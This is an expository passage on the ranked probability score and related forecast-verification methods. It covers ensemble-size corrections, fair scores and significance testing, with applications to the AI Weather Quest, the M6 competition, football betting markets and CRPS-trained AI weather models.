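The RPS is strictly proper, and it remains so when divided by a fixed number, but it can lose this property when the divisor depends on the outcome. *Kairosis* (2024) reports Gneiting and Raftery's observation that skill scores are generally not strictly proper unless the reference forecast gets the same score whatever the outcome. With two categories, only a reference of 0.5 meets this condition, and with more, the reference must put half its probability on each end of the scale.

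Computing one ratio over many forecasts reduces the problem, because each outcome then has little effect on the divisor. In the example with three equally likely categories, the honest probability for the middle one is 0.333, but the best one to report is 0.56 with one forecast per ratio, 0.44 with two, 0.35 with ten and 0.335 with a hundred. This is what Wilson (2008) means by calling skill scores "only asymptotically proper".

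Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, add that the skill score stays proper if the climatology comes from other years and the divisor is the constant score that climatology would get in the long run. If the climatology comes from the events being forecast, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample.

Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that no proper score of the usual additive kind can give all unskilled forecasts the same expected result. If it rains on 30% of days, a strictly proper score must give a constant forecast of 0.3 a better expected result than a constant forecast of 0.9, though neither shows any knowledge of the day's weather. Zero skill therefore has no single meaning, and a system can score better than one unskilled reference but worse than another. They suggest that dropping the word "skill" and comparing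 the raw scores of pairs of systems can avoid some of these difficulties.

### The penalty for a small ensemble

Suppose that an ensemble's probability for each category is the share of its m model runs, or members, that fall there, and that the members are independent draws from the true distribution. At a boundary with true cumulative probability Q_k, the share of members below the boundary is Q_k on average, but it varies by chance with a variance of Q_k(1 − Q_k)/m. The expected squared gap for a forecast P_k is, as before, (P_k − Q_k)² + Q_k(1 − Q_k). Averaging over all the ensembles that chance could produce turns the first term into that variance:

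$$E\left[(P_k - O_k)^2\right] = \frac{Q_k(1-Q_k)}{m} + Q_k(1-Q_k) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)Q_k(1-Q_k)$$

The same factor applies at every boundary, so the expected RPS is (1 + 1/m) times what the true distribution would score. Ten members drawn from climatology have an expected RPS 1.1 times that of climatology itself, and hence an RPSS of −0.10. The table shows the effect on ensembles drawn from the true distribution, for different levels of underlying skill:

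| RPSS with unlimited members | 5 members | 10 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Ferro and colleagues point out that a small ensemble can therefore be better than random and still have negative skill. With ten members, the underlying RPSS must exceed 1/11, or about 0.09, for the measured RPSS to be positive.

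Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, correct for this by handicapping the reference in the same way:

$$\text{RPSS}_D = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{RPS}}}{\overline{\text{RPS}}_{\text{clim}} + D}$$

D is the extra RPS that an ensemble of m random draws from climatology would have. They call it the ensemble's "intrinsic unreliability", because chance makes the share of members in each category differ from that category's probability. Their formula for D is a double sum over the category probabilities, but Tippett proved that it equals the RPS of climatology divided by m. With three equally likely categories and ten members, D is 0.044. For an ensemble with a mean RPS of 0.44, the correction then raises the RPSS from 0.01 to 0.10.

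Tippett also showed that the correction is exact only for reliable forecasts. If a model's ten members always agree on a category picked at random, adding more members leaves the RPSS at −1.00, so there is no penalty to remove. The correction for ten members still raises the score to −0.82. In Tippett's simulations of very overconfident ensembles, the corrected RPSS was further from the value for unlimited members than the uncorrected one was. For underconfident ensembles, the corrected RPSS was slightly too low.

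### Fair scores

Ferro and colleagues avoid assuming reliability by estimating the penalty from the disagreement among the members:

$$\text{adjusted RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left[(P_k - O_k)^2 - \frac{P_k(1-P_k)}{m-1}\right]$$

Suppose one of ten members predicts a dry day, three predict light rain, four moderate rain and two heavy rain. These proportions match the probabilities in the original rainfall forecast, which had an RPS of 0.21 when moderate rain fell. The adjustment subtracts (0.09 + 0.24 + 0.16)/9 = 0.054, leaving 0.156. In the distance formula, the ordinary RPS's credit for spread includes pairs that match a member with itself, at a distance of zero. Leaving out those pairs raises the credit from 0.49 to 0.54, which accounts for the adjustment.

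The adjustment also removes an incentive to make ensembles too narrow. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the example of an event with a probability of 1/4 and an ensemble with one member, which must forecast yes or no. A member that always forecasts no is wrong a quarter of the time, so its average Brier score is 1/4. A member drawn at random from the correct distribution forecasts yes a quarter of the time. It is wrong with probability 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8, so its average score is worse.

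With two members, the ordinary Brier score is still best when the members never predict the event. With four members, it is best when each has a 0.17 probability of predicting the event, and with eight, 0.21. The CRPS has the same fault. For a normally distributed quantity, it is best when the members have 38% of the correct standard deviation in an ensemble of two, and 79% in an ensemble of eight.

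Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. The adjusted RPS is fair for two or more independent members. No useful fair score exists for one member, because a forecaster can always work out which answer has the best expected score and give it every time. Fairness also means that, for a yes-or-no event, an ensemble with nine of ten members right gets the same perfect score as one with all ten right. Otherwise, a forecaster who thought the event unlikely would gain by suppressing the occasional "yes".

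If the members are correlated, the right adjustment depends on the strength of the correlation, and Ferro shows that for some kinds of dependence no useful fair score exists. Estimating the correlation from the ensemble being tested produces a score that is no longer fair.

The adjustment may matter little in practice. Ferro compared seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France. The adjustment lowered the mean CRPS from 51 to 49 mm per month for ECMWF (standard error 8.8 mm) and from 42 to 39 mm per month for Météo-France (standard error 6.5 mm). The French forecasts scored better with or without the adjustment.

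### When not to correct

The probabilities a farmer receives from a ten-member ensemble include sampling error. The ordinary RPS is the right score for judging them, because a score corrected for ensemble size would describe a forecast that nobody issued. Tippett likewise sees no problem with the effect of ensemble size when the aim is to compare forecast quality, since a better RPSS is welcome whether it comes from a better model or from more members.

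*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2014) lists three cases where the correction helps to find the better model: testing a new model with a few members before running a full ensemble, comparing ensembles of different sizes, and tuning a model's settings. It illustrates the second with ECMWF's forecasts of European summer temperatures. With the ordinary logarithmic score, a forecast made from 29 randomly chosen past summers did better than one made from ten members of ECMWF's model. After correction, the model did better at every ensemble size.

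One can also draw random subsets of the larger ensemble, each the size of the smaller one, and average their scores. This takes more computing, and it can't show how well the smaller ensemble would do with more members. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) corrects the RPSS for ensemble size to compare machine-learning forecasts with ECMWF's.

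### Do more categories show more skill?

The RPSS hardly changes with the number of categories if forecast quality stays the same. It is a weighted average of the skill at each boundary, so adding boundaries changes it only if the skill at the new ones is different. Tippett and colleagues tested this with simulated, normally distributed forecasts and outcomes with correlation r. With three, five or seven categories, the RPSS stayed close to 1 − √(1 − r²), which is 0.20 for r = 0.6, and declined very slightly as they added categories.

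They also used a logarithmic skill score, which is the difference between the mean logarithmic scores of the reference and the forecast. Splitting categories raises this score on average if the forecasts are reliable, because a more detailed forecast contains more information. For r = 0.6, it can rise to at most −½ ln(1 − r²) = 0.22. A related score, based on the ratio of the two logarithmic scores instead of their difference, falls towards zero as the number of categories grows, however good the forecasts are.

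For a single forecast the RPSS can move a lot. In one of their examples, the highest category occurs, and merging the two categories at each end of the scale has these effects:

| Categories | RPS of forecast | RPS of climatology | RPSS | Logarithmic skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.69 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Three | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Tippett and colleagues then examined real El Niño forecasts for 1982 to 2015 from a group of North American climate models. Going from three categories to five lowered the RPSS significantly for only two models, by 0.033 and 0.021. Going from five to seven lowered it for every model, but the typical drop for the combined forecast was 0.01. Since the simulated forecasts also lost a little RPSS, these drops are weak evidence that the extra detail was poor. The logarithmic skill score of the combined forecast rose significantly for winter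 months, even at some lead times of more than six months. Where forecasts had little skill, it penalised extra categories more than the RPSS did. The researchers concluded that forecasts could usefully distinguish weak, moderate and strong events, whereas the RPSS alone would have shown only that the extra categories did little harm.

### Comparing forecasters on the same events

Some weeks are harder to forecast than others. If two forecasters cover the same weeks, subtracting their scores week by week removes much of this variation. Here are ten weeks of RPS values for forecasters A and B:

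| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| B − A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.051. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.016 for their mean, so the mean difference of 0.05 is about three standard errors from zero. A 95% confidence interval for the mean difference, based on the t-distribution for ten values, is 0.01 to 0.09. Treating the two rows as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.147, nine times as large, and A's advantage would look like chance.

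Published tables often leave out the information needed to tell whether a difference in scores shows a difference in skill. *SimCast-S2S* (Dang and Mamalakis, 2026) reports a mean absolute error of 1.30 ± 0.06 for its rainfall model and 1.32 ± 0.06 for ECMWF's, in hundredths of a standard deviation. The ± figures describe how much each model's error varies between test cases. They don't show whether the difference of 0.02 is reliable, which depends on how much the difference itself varies.

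Bootstrapping gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution. One draws ten of the weekly differences at random, allowing repeats, calculates their mean, and does this thousands of times. Here, the middle 95% of the means run from about 0.02 to 0.08. This interval is narrower than the first because the bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty in very small samples.

Wheatcroft recommends bootstrapping the differences in score rather than the skill score, because the skill score is a ratio and is biased in small samples. Suppose two equally good systems score 0.4 and 0.5 in one sample and 0.5 and 0.4 in another. The differences average zero, but the skill scores of the first system relative to the second are 0.20 and −0.25, which average −0.025. Wheatcroft gives an example with point forecasts in which two equally accurate systems have an expected skill score of −2/(N − 2) for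 N forecasts, or −0.25 for ten. A test based on the skill score would therefore find the reference better too often.

Tippett and colleagues use a sign test, which counts how often each forecaster wins. A won eight of the ten weeks, and two equally matched forecasters would produce a result at least that good for A 5.5% of the time. A few extreme scores don't distort the test, but it ignores the size of each win. The baker who moved a probability of 0.1 from five cake orders to four would beat an honest rival in 80% of weeks despite having a worse expected RPS, so over many weeks a sign test would favour the dishonest baker.

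### Neighbouring weeks and places

These calculations assume that the differences are independent. If a dry spell lasts a month and A handles dry spells better, four weeks of good scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Suppose that differences one week apart have a correlation of 0.5, and that the correlation halves with each further week. In a long series, each week would provide a third as much evidence as an independent one. For the ten weeks above, the standard error would rise from 0.016 to about 0.026, and A's lead would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level.

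The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test in 1995 that allows for this. It divides the mean difference d̄ by a standard error that includes the covariances between nearby differences:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j\right)}}$$

Here γ̂_0 is the variance of the differences, γ̂_j is the covariance between differences j weeks apart, and h is the number of weeks ahead being forecast. Weekly forecasts for three weeks ahead overlap, so a surprise in one week can affect three consecutive forecasts. The sum therefore stops at h − 1, though differences that stay correlated for longer need more terms. In large samples, a test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For one-week-ahead forecasts the sum disappears, and the test is essentially the calculation above. A bootstrap can also allow for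 dependence by drawing blocks of consecutive weeks instead of single weeks.

Dependence between places can be even stronger. If every pair of 1,000 points on a map had a correlation of 0.2, their average would be no more precise than that of five independent points, and adding more points would barely help. It is safer to average the differences over the whole map for each date and then test those averages.

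Maps that test each point separately can also show significant skill by chance. Dang and Mamalakis put dots where their model's skill is significant at the 2.5% level, based on 1,000 bootstrap samples. A model with no skill would still have dots on about 2.5% of the map, and because neighbouring points have similar weather, the dots would tend to form clusters that look like real skill. Tippett and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their El Niño results, where one model had significant skill at some long lead times but not at shorter ones.

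Small differences take a long time to confirm. With the same weekly variation as in the example, a true difference of 0.01 would equal two standard errors only after about 106 independent weeks. If the weekly differences were correlated as described above, it would take roughly six years.

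## What have comparisons based on the score found?

Weather forecasts for three or four weeks ahead often score worse than climatology. ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest in August 2025 to find out whether machine learning could do better. Every Thursday, teams submit worldwide forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall for days 19 to 25 ("week three") and days 26 to 32 ("week four").

For each place and date, ECMWF takes 100 past values, from five dates around the target in each of 20 years, and sets boundaries that divide them into five equally common categories. The reference forecast gives each category a probability of 0.2. Its average RPS is 0.80 if the categories stay equally common, so an RPSS of 0.05 means an average RPS of 0.76. ECMWF leaves out deserts where even the wettest fifth of weeks has no rain, because all the boundaries there would be zero.

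In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2025) scored a year of forecasts from the physical models of six weather services before the competition began. Only ECMWF's and Canada's models consistently beat climatology. Correcting for ensemble size lifted the Korean and Japanese models above climatology for temperature and pressure, but the competition doesn't make this correction. The observations used for grading also come from an ECMWF system, which may favour models that resemble ECMWF's.

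### Five models, then seven

A second article, *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), covers the first two 13-week periods. Averaged over the three variables, five models beat climatology at both lead times from September to November 2025, and seven did so from December to February. According to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026), 18 teams were eligible for the second ranking, so most of them would have scored better by submitting 0.2 for every category.

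MicroDuet, built by a team from Microsoft and several universities, came first in both periods. It uses machine learning to correct errors in the forecasts of ECMWF's physical model, the IFS. Talib and colleagues used a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the weekly RPSS of MicroDuet and the IFS. The test ranks the weekly differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one model. MicroDuet was significantly better for all three variables at both lead times. The best model that used no physical forecasts, ECMWF's AIFShera, was significantly better than the IFS only for rainfall.

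The test treats weeks as independent, which overstates the evidence if good weeks come in runs. Talib and colleagues also chose the best model of each type using results from those same weeks, and the best of many models usually owes a little of its score to luck. But MicroDuet led in both periods, which would be unlikely by luck alone.

It is easier to see where the gains come from in a much simpler entry, LPM. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China adjusted the IFS forecasts without training a model, and came second in week three and third in week four. These are the RPSS values for December to February:

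| Variable | LPM, week 3 | IFS, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | IFS, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Air pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

All of these scores are small. If forecasts are normally distributed and their probabilities are correct, an RPSS of 0.062 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between forecast and outcome, and to an RMSE about 6% below that of climatology. The IFS's score of −0.005 is not a clear failure, because it has about 100 members, and chance variation among that many independent draws would lower the RPSS by about 0.01.

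LPM's lead on rainfall came from how it converted the IFS runs into probabilities, since Peng's slides list no correction to the rainfall amounts. It converted the runs twice, once with category boundaries based on the model's own past forecasts and once with boundaries based on past weather, and then blended the results. The MAE and RMSE of the amounts in millimetres would have stayed the same, so neither would have shown the improvement. For air pressure, Peng subtracted the average error of the previous three weeks and scored worse than the IFS. That average may have reflected a passing weather pattern rather than a lasting fault in the model.

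### New entrants or better models?

Talib and colleagues took the rise from five models to seven as a sign that teams were refining their systems. A member of the competition's advisory board asked how much of the improvement came from newcomers instead. ECMWF then counted the models with a positive average RPSS in each week, and marked those that had taken part in at least 80% of weeks (*Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results*, 2026). The total grew, but the number of established models above climatology stayed fairly stable, so newcomers accounted for much of the rise. Skill was also unusually high during an El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and several heatwaves, so part of the rise may reflect more predictable weather.

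Other teams led later in the year. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (a joint team of the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March to May 2026. More than 45 teams competed over the first year. Looking back on that year, ECMWF (2026) stresses the value of correcting physical forecasts and combining several models.

The choice of score can affect where models appear to have skill. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tests forecasts of when the monsoon will reach different parts of India, with five-day periods as categories. Models beat climatology over a larger area under the RPS than under the Brier score, because their forecasts were often close to the correct five-day period but not exact. Climatology had an RPS of about 0.5 in the recent test years and about 0.75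 in 2004 to 2021, so a score of 0.6 would have been worse than climatology in the recent years but better than it in the earlier period.

### Ranking shares and funds

*The M6 forecasting competition* describes a year-long contest, starting in March 2022, to forecast the returns of 100 assets. Half were American shares and half were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Every four weeks, teams could update their probabilities that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100, from bottom to top.

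The organisers divided the RPS by five, so their benchmark, a probability of 0.2 for every category, scored 0.16 instead of 0.80. Apart from ties, exactly 20 assets fall in each category, so the benchmark averages 0.16 in every period, whatever the markets do.

Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, 38 beat the benchmark, and only three beat it in all 12 periods. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024) reports that the best score was 0.1565 and that its own method came eighth with 0.1573. The winning score was 2.2% better than the score for giving every category the same probability. The median score was 0.162, but the mean was 0.179 because some teams did very badly. Even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark were overconfident. When they gave a category a probability well above 0.3, it occurred less often than they predicted.

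A forecaster could beat the benchmark without any idea of which assets would do best. *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (2023), a paper by contestants, points out that even in an efficient market, some assets are riskier than others. Volatile assets tend to finish near the top or the bottom, and stable ones near the middle. Suppose that half the assets are of each kind, with these true probabilities:

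| Asset | Bottom fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Top fifth | RPS of true probabilities | RPS of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.179 | 0.182 |
| Stable | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.157 | 0.160 |

A forecaster who knew only which assets were volatile would average an RPS of 0.157, nearly as good as the winner's. The mean and median are in the middle category for volatile and non-volatile assets alike, as they are for the benchmark, so MAE and RMSE would have shown no difference between this forecaster and the benchmark.

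Teams also submitted portfolios, which the organisers judged by return divided by risk. Among the 138 teams that made their own forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment results was 0.04. Of all 163 teams, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark, which held equal amounts of every asset, and 11 beat both. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 11 teams would be expected to beat both (38 × 47 / 163).

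This is weak evidence that good forecasts are useless to investors. Knowing that an asset is volatile improves the RPS of its forecast but is not enough to decide whether to buy it. The risk of a portfolio also depends on how its assets move together, which separate forecasts for each asset do not describe. Many teams seem to have ignored their own forecasts when investing, and the 15 best investors did not put more money into the assets they forecast most accurately. One year is also a short time to tell skilful investors from lucky ones.

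The average of all 138 teams' forecasts beat the benchmark, which only 38 of the teams did on their own. The RPS of the averaged probabilities can never be worse than the average of the teams' separate scores, and averaging also reduces the effect of individual teams' overconfidence.

### A football model against the betting market

Betting prices already reflect much of what people know. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, tested whether a statistical model could improve on them in Serie A, Italy's top football league. The model estimates each club's strength in attack and defence from past goals, giving more weight to recent matches, and converts these estimates into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. Pitcan refitted it every two weeks using only earlier matches. To get the market's probabilities, Pitcan took the closing prices,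 the last ones before kick-off, and removed the bookmaker's profit margin.

These results cover 2,660 matches over seven seasons and use the normalised RPS. Accuracy is the share of matches in which the forecast's most probable result occurred.

| Forecast | RPS | 95% interval | Logarithmic score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.1905 | 0.1856–0.1957 | 0.962 | 54.8% |
| Model based on goals | 0.1972 | 0.1921–0.2024 | 0.986 | 53.4% |
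| Model based on shots on target | 0.2001 | 0.1959–0.2042 | 0.996 | 52.9% |
| Past frequencies of each result | 0.2318 | 0.2292–0.2344 | 1.085 | 40.6% |
| One third for each result | 0.2340 | 0.2312–0.2367 | 1.099 | 40.6% |

The market has an RPSS of 0.18 relative to past frequencies, and the goals model has an RPSS of 0.15. Their separate intervals overlap, but a paired bootstrap estimates the difference in RPS at 0.0067, with a 95% interval of 0.0046 to 0.0088. The market also had the better RPS in all seven seasons, by between 0.0044 and 0.0101. The logarithmic score ranks the five forecasts in the same order, so the dispute over which score suits football does not affect the ranking.

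MAE would have been a poor way to compare these forecasts. With the results numbered 1, 2 and 3, the median is a draw whenever neither team has more than a 50% chance of winning. Forecasts of 0.45, 0.28, 0.27 and of 0.27, 0.28, 0.45 would therefore get the same absolute error, though they favour opposite teams. After a home win, their normalised RPS values are 0.19 and 0.37. RMSE would distinguish the two forecasts by their means, but would not reflect their spread.

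A forecast that loses to the market could still contain something the market has missed. To check, Pitcan combined the two, giving each result a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{market}}^{\,1-w} \times p_{\text{model}}^{\,w}$$

and looked for the weight w that gave the best logarithmic score on earlier seasons. The best weight for the goals model was zero, and any larger weight made the score steadily worse. The shots model earned a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, so it contained some additional information. Combined with the market, it too earned zero.

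The market scored better than the goals model because it distinguished better between matches, so its probabilities were further from the average. It was not better calibrated. Pitcan tested calibration by measuring how fast the actual frequency of home wins rose with the forecast probability. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher slope means that the forecasts are too cautious. The slope was 0.995 for the goals model and 1.103 for the market. The model's probabilities are still usable for other purposes, and Pitcan used them to simulate the rest of a season and estimate how much each match mattered to a club trying to avoid relegation.

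Closing prices include late news about injuries and line-ups, which the model is never given, so the study doesn't show how the model would do with equal information. Small programming errors could also have reversed the outcome. When the auditors of Pitcan's code deliberately gave the model slightly more data than it should have had, its RPS improved by 0.0123, nearly twice the amount by which it had trailed the closing prices.

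### Training weather models on the score

A score can also guide how a forecasting model learns. Early AI weather models learned to minimise squared error, and their maps became blurred as they looked further ahead. Suppose that a storm will bring 20 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. These are the average scores, added over both towns:

| Forecast | Squared error of the mean | CRPS |
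|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in the first town, none in the second | 400 | 20 mm |
| 10 mm in both towns | 200 | 20 mm |
| 50% chance of 20 mm and 50% chance of none in each town | 200 | 10 mm |

Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall in one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecaster who names the wrong town is penalised twice, once for the rain that did not fall there and once for the rain that fell in the other town. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Because of it, a forecast of 10 mm in both towns has a lower squared error on average than one that names a single town, although 10 mm in both cannot happen. The CRPS is better on average for a forecast that gives both real possibilities.

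A blurred map can have a lower RMSE than a realistic one. If an ensemble's members come from the true distribution, a single member has an RMSE 1.41 times that of the ensemble mean, because it adds its own random variation to that of the weather.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained a version of ECMWF's AI model on the CRPS. During training, the model makes two or four forecasts from the same starting point, with different random noise in each, and the CRPS compares the group with what happened. With so few forecasts, the ordinary CRPS would reward too little spread among them. The fair version corrects this, but if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the score is zero however wrong the other is. They therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which gives a penalty of 1.25 when one forecast is exactly right and the other is off by 100 units.

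The older AIFS has a largely similar design but was trained on squared error, and its forecasts progressively lost small-scale detail. The CRPS version showed no visible blurring after ten days, but the score was only part of the reason. In early tests, small-scale variation in the new model's forecasts instead grew until the contours on its maps became wiggly, so Lang and colleagues had to smooth part of the model's input at each step to keep the variation realistic.

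In 15-day forecasts from February to September 2024, with 50 members each, the new model improved on ECMWF's physical ensemble by 5 to 20% for most upper-air variables, on both the CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean. Because this compares an AI model with a physical one, it doesn't isolate the effect of training on the CRPS. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson report gains of up to 25% for the version that ECMWF now runs every day, though the physical ensemble remained better for wind near the ground.

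Ensemble spread is harder to get right. In a reliable ensemble, the standard deviation of the members should on average match the RMSE of their mean, since the actual weather should differ from the mean about as much as the members do. Ensembles of models trained on squared error tend to have too little spread, because blurring makes the members alike. AIFS-CRPS had too much spread for several variables outside the tropics, and its spread matched its error less well than the physical ensemble's did for one standard measure of upper-air pressure patterns. This is probably because ECMWF starts the members from deliberately varied conditions, which it designed for the physical model's larger errors. During AIFS-CRPS's training, the members all started from the same conditions, so the training never penalised this extra variation.

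The regional model HRRRCast had the opposite problem, with too little spread in its forecasts. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares a version trained on the CRPS with a diffusion version, which produces forecasts by gradually removing noise from random images. The diffusion version had too little spread for many variables. The CRPS version was substantially closer to the right amount, but still had too little for rainfall and radar echoes, the variables that matter most for heavy storms.

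ECMWF still runs a model trained on squared error alongside its ensemble. In *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the blurring but note that such models can still give useful forecasts of extreme events. These models also take less compute to train, so they are convenient for trying out new features.
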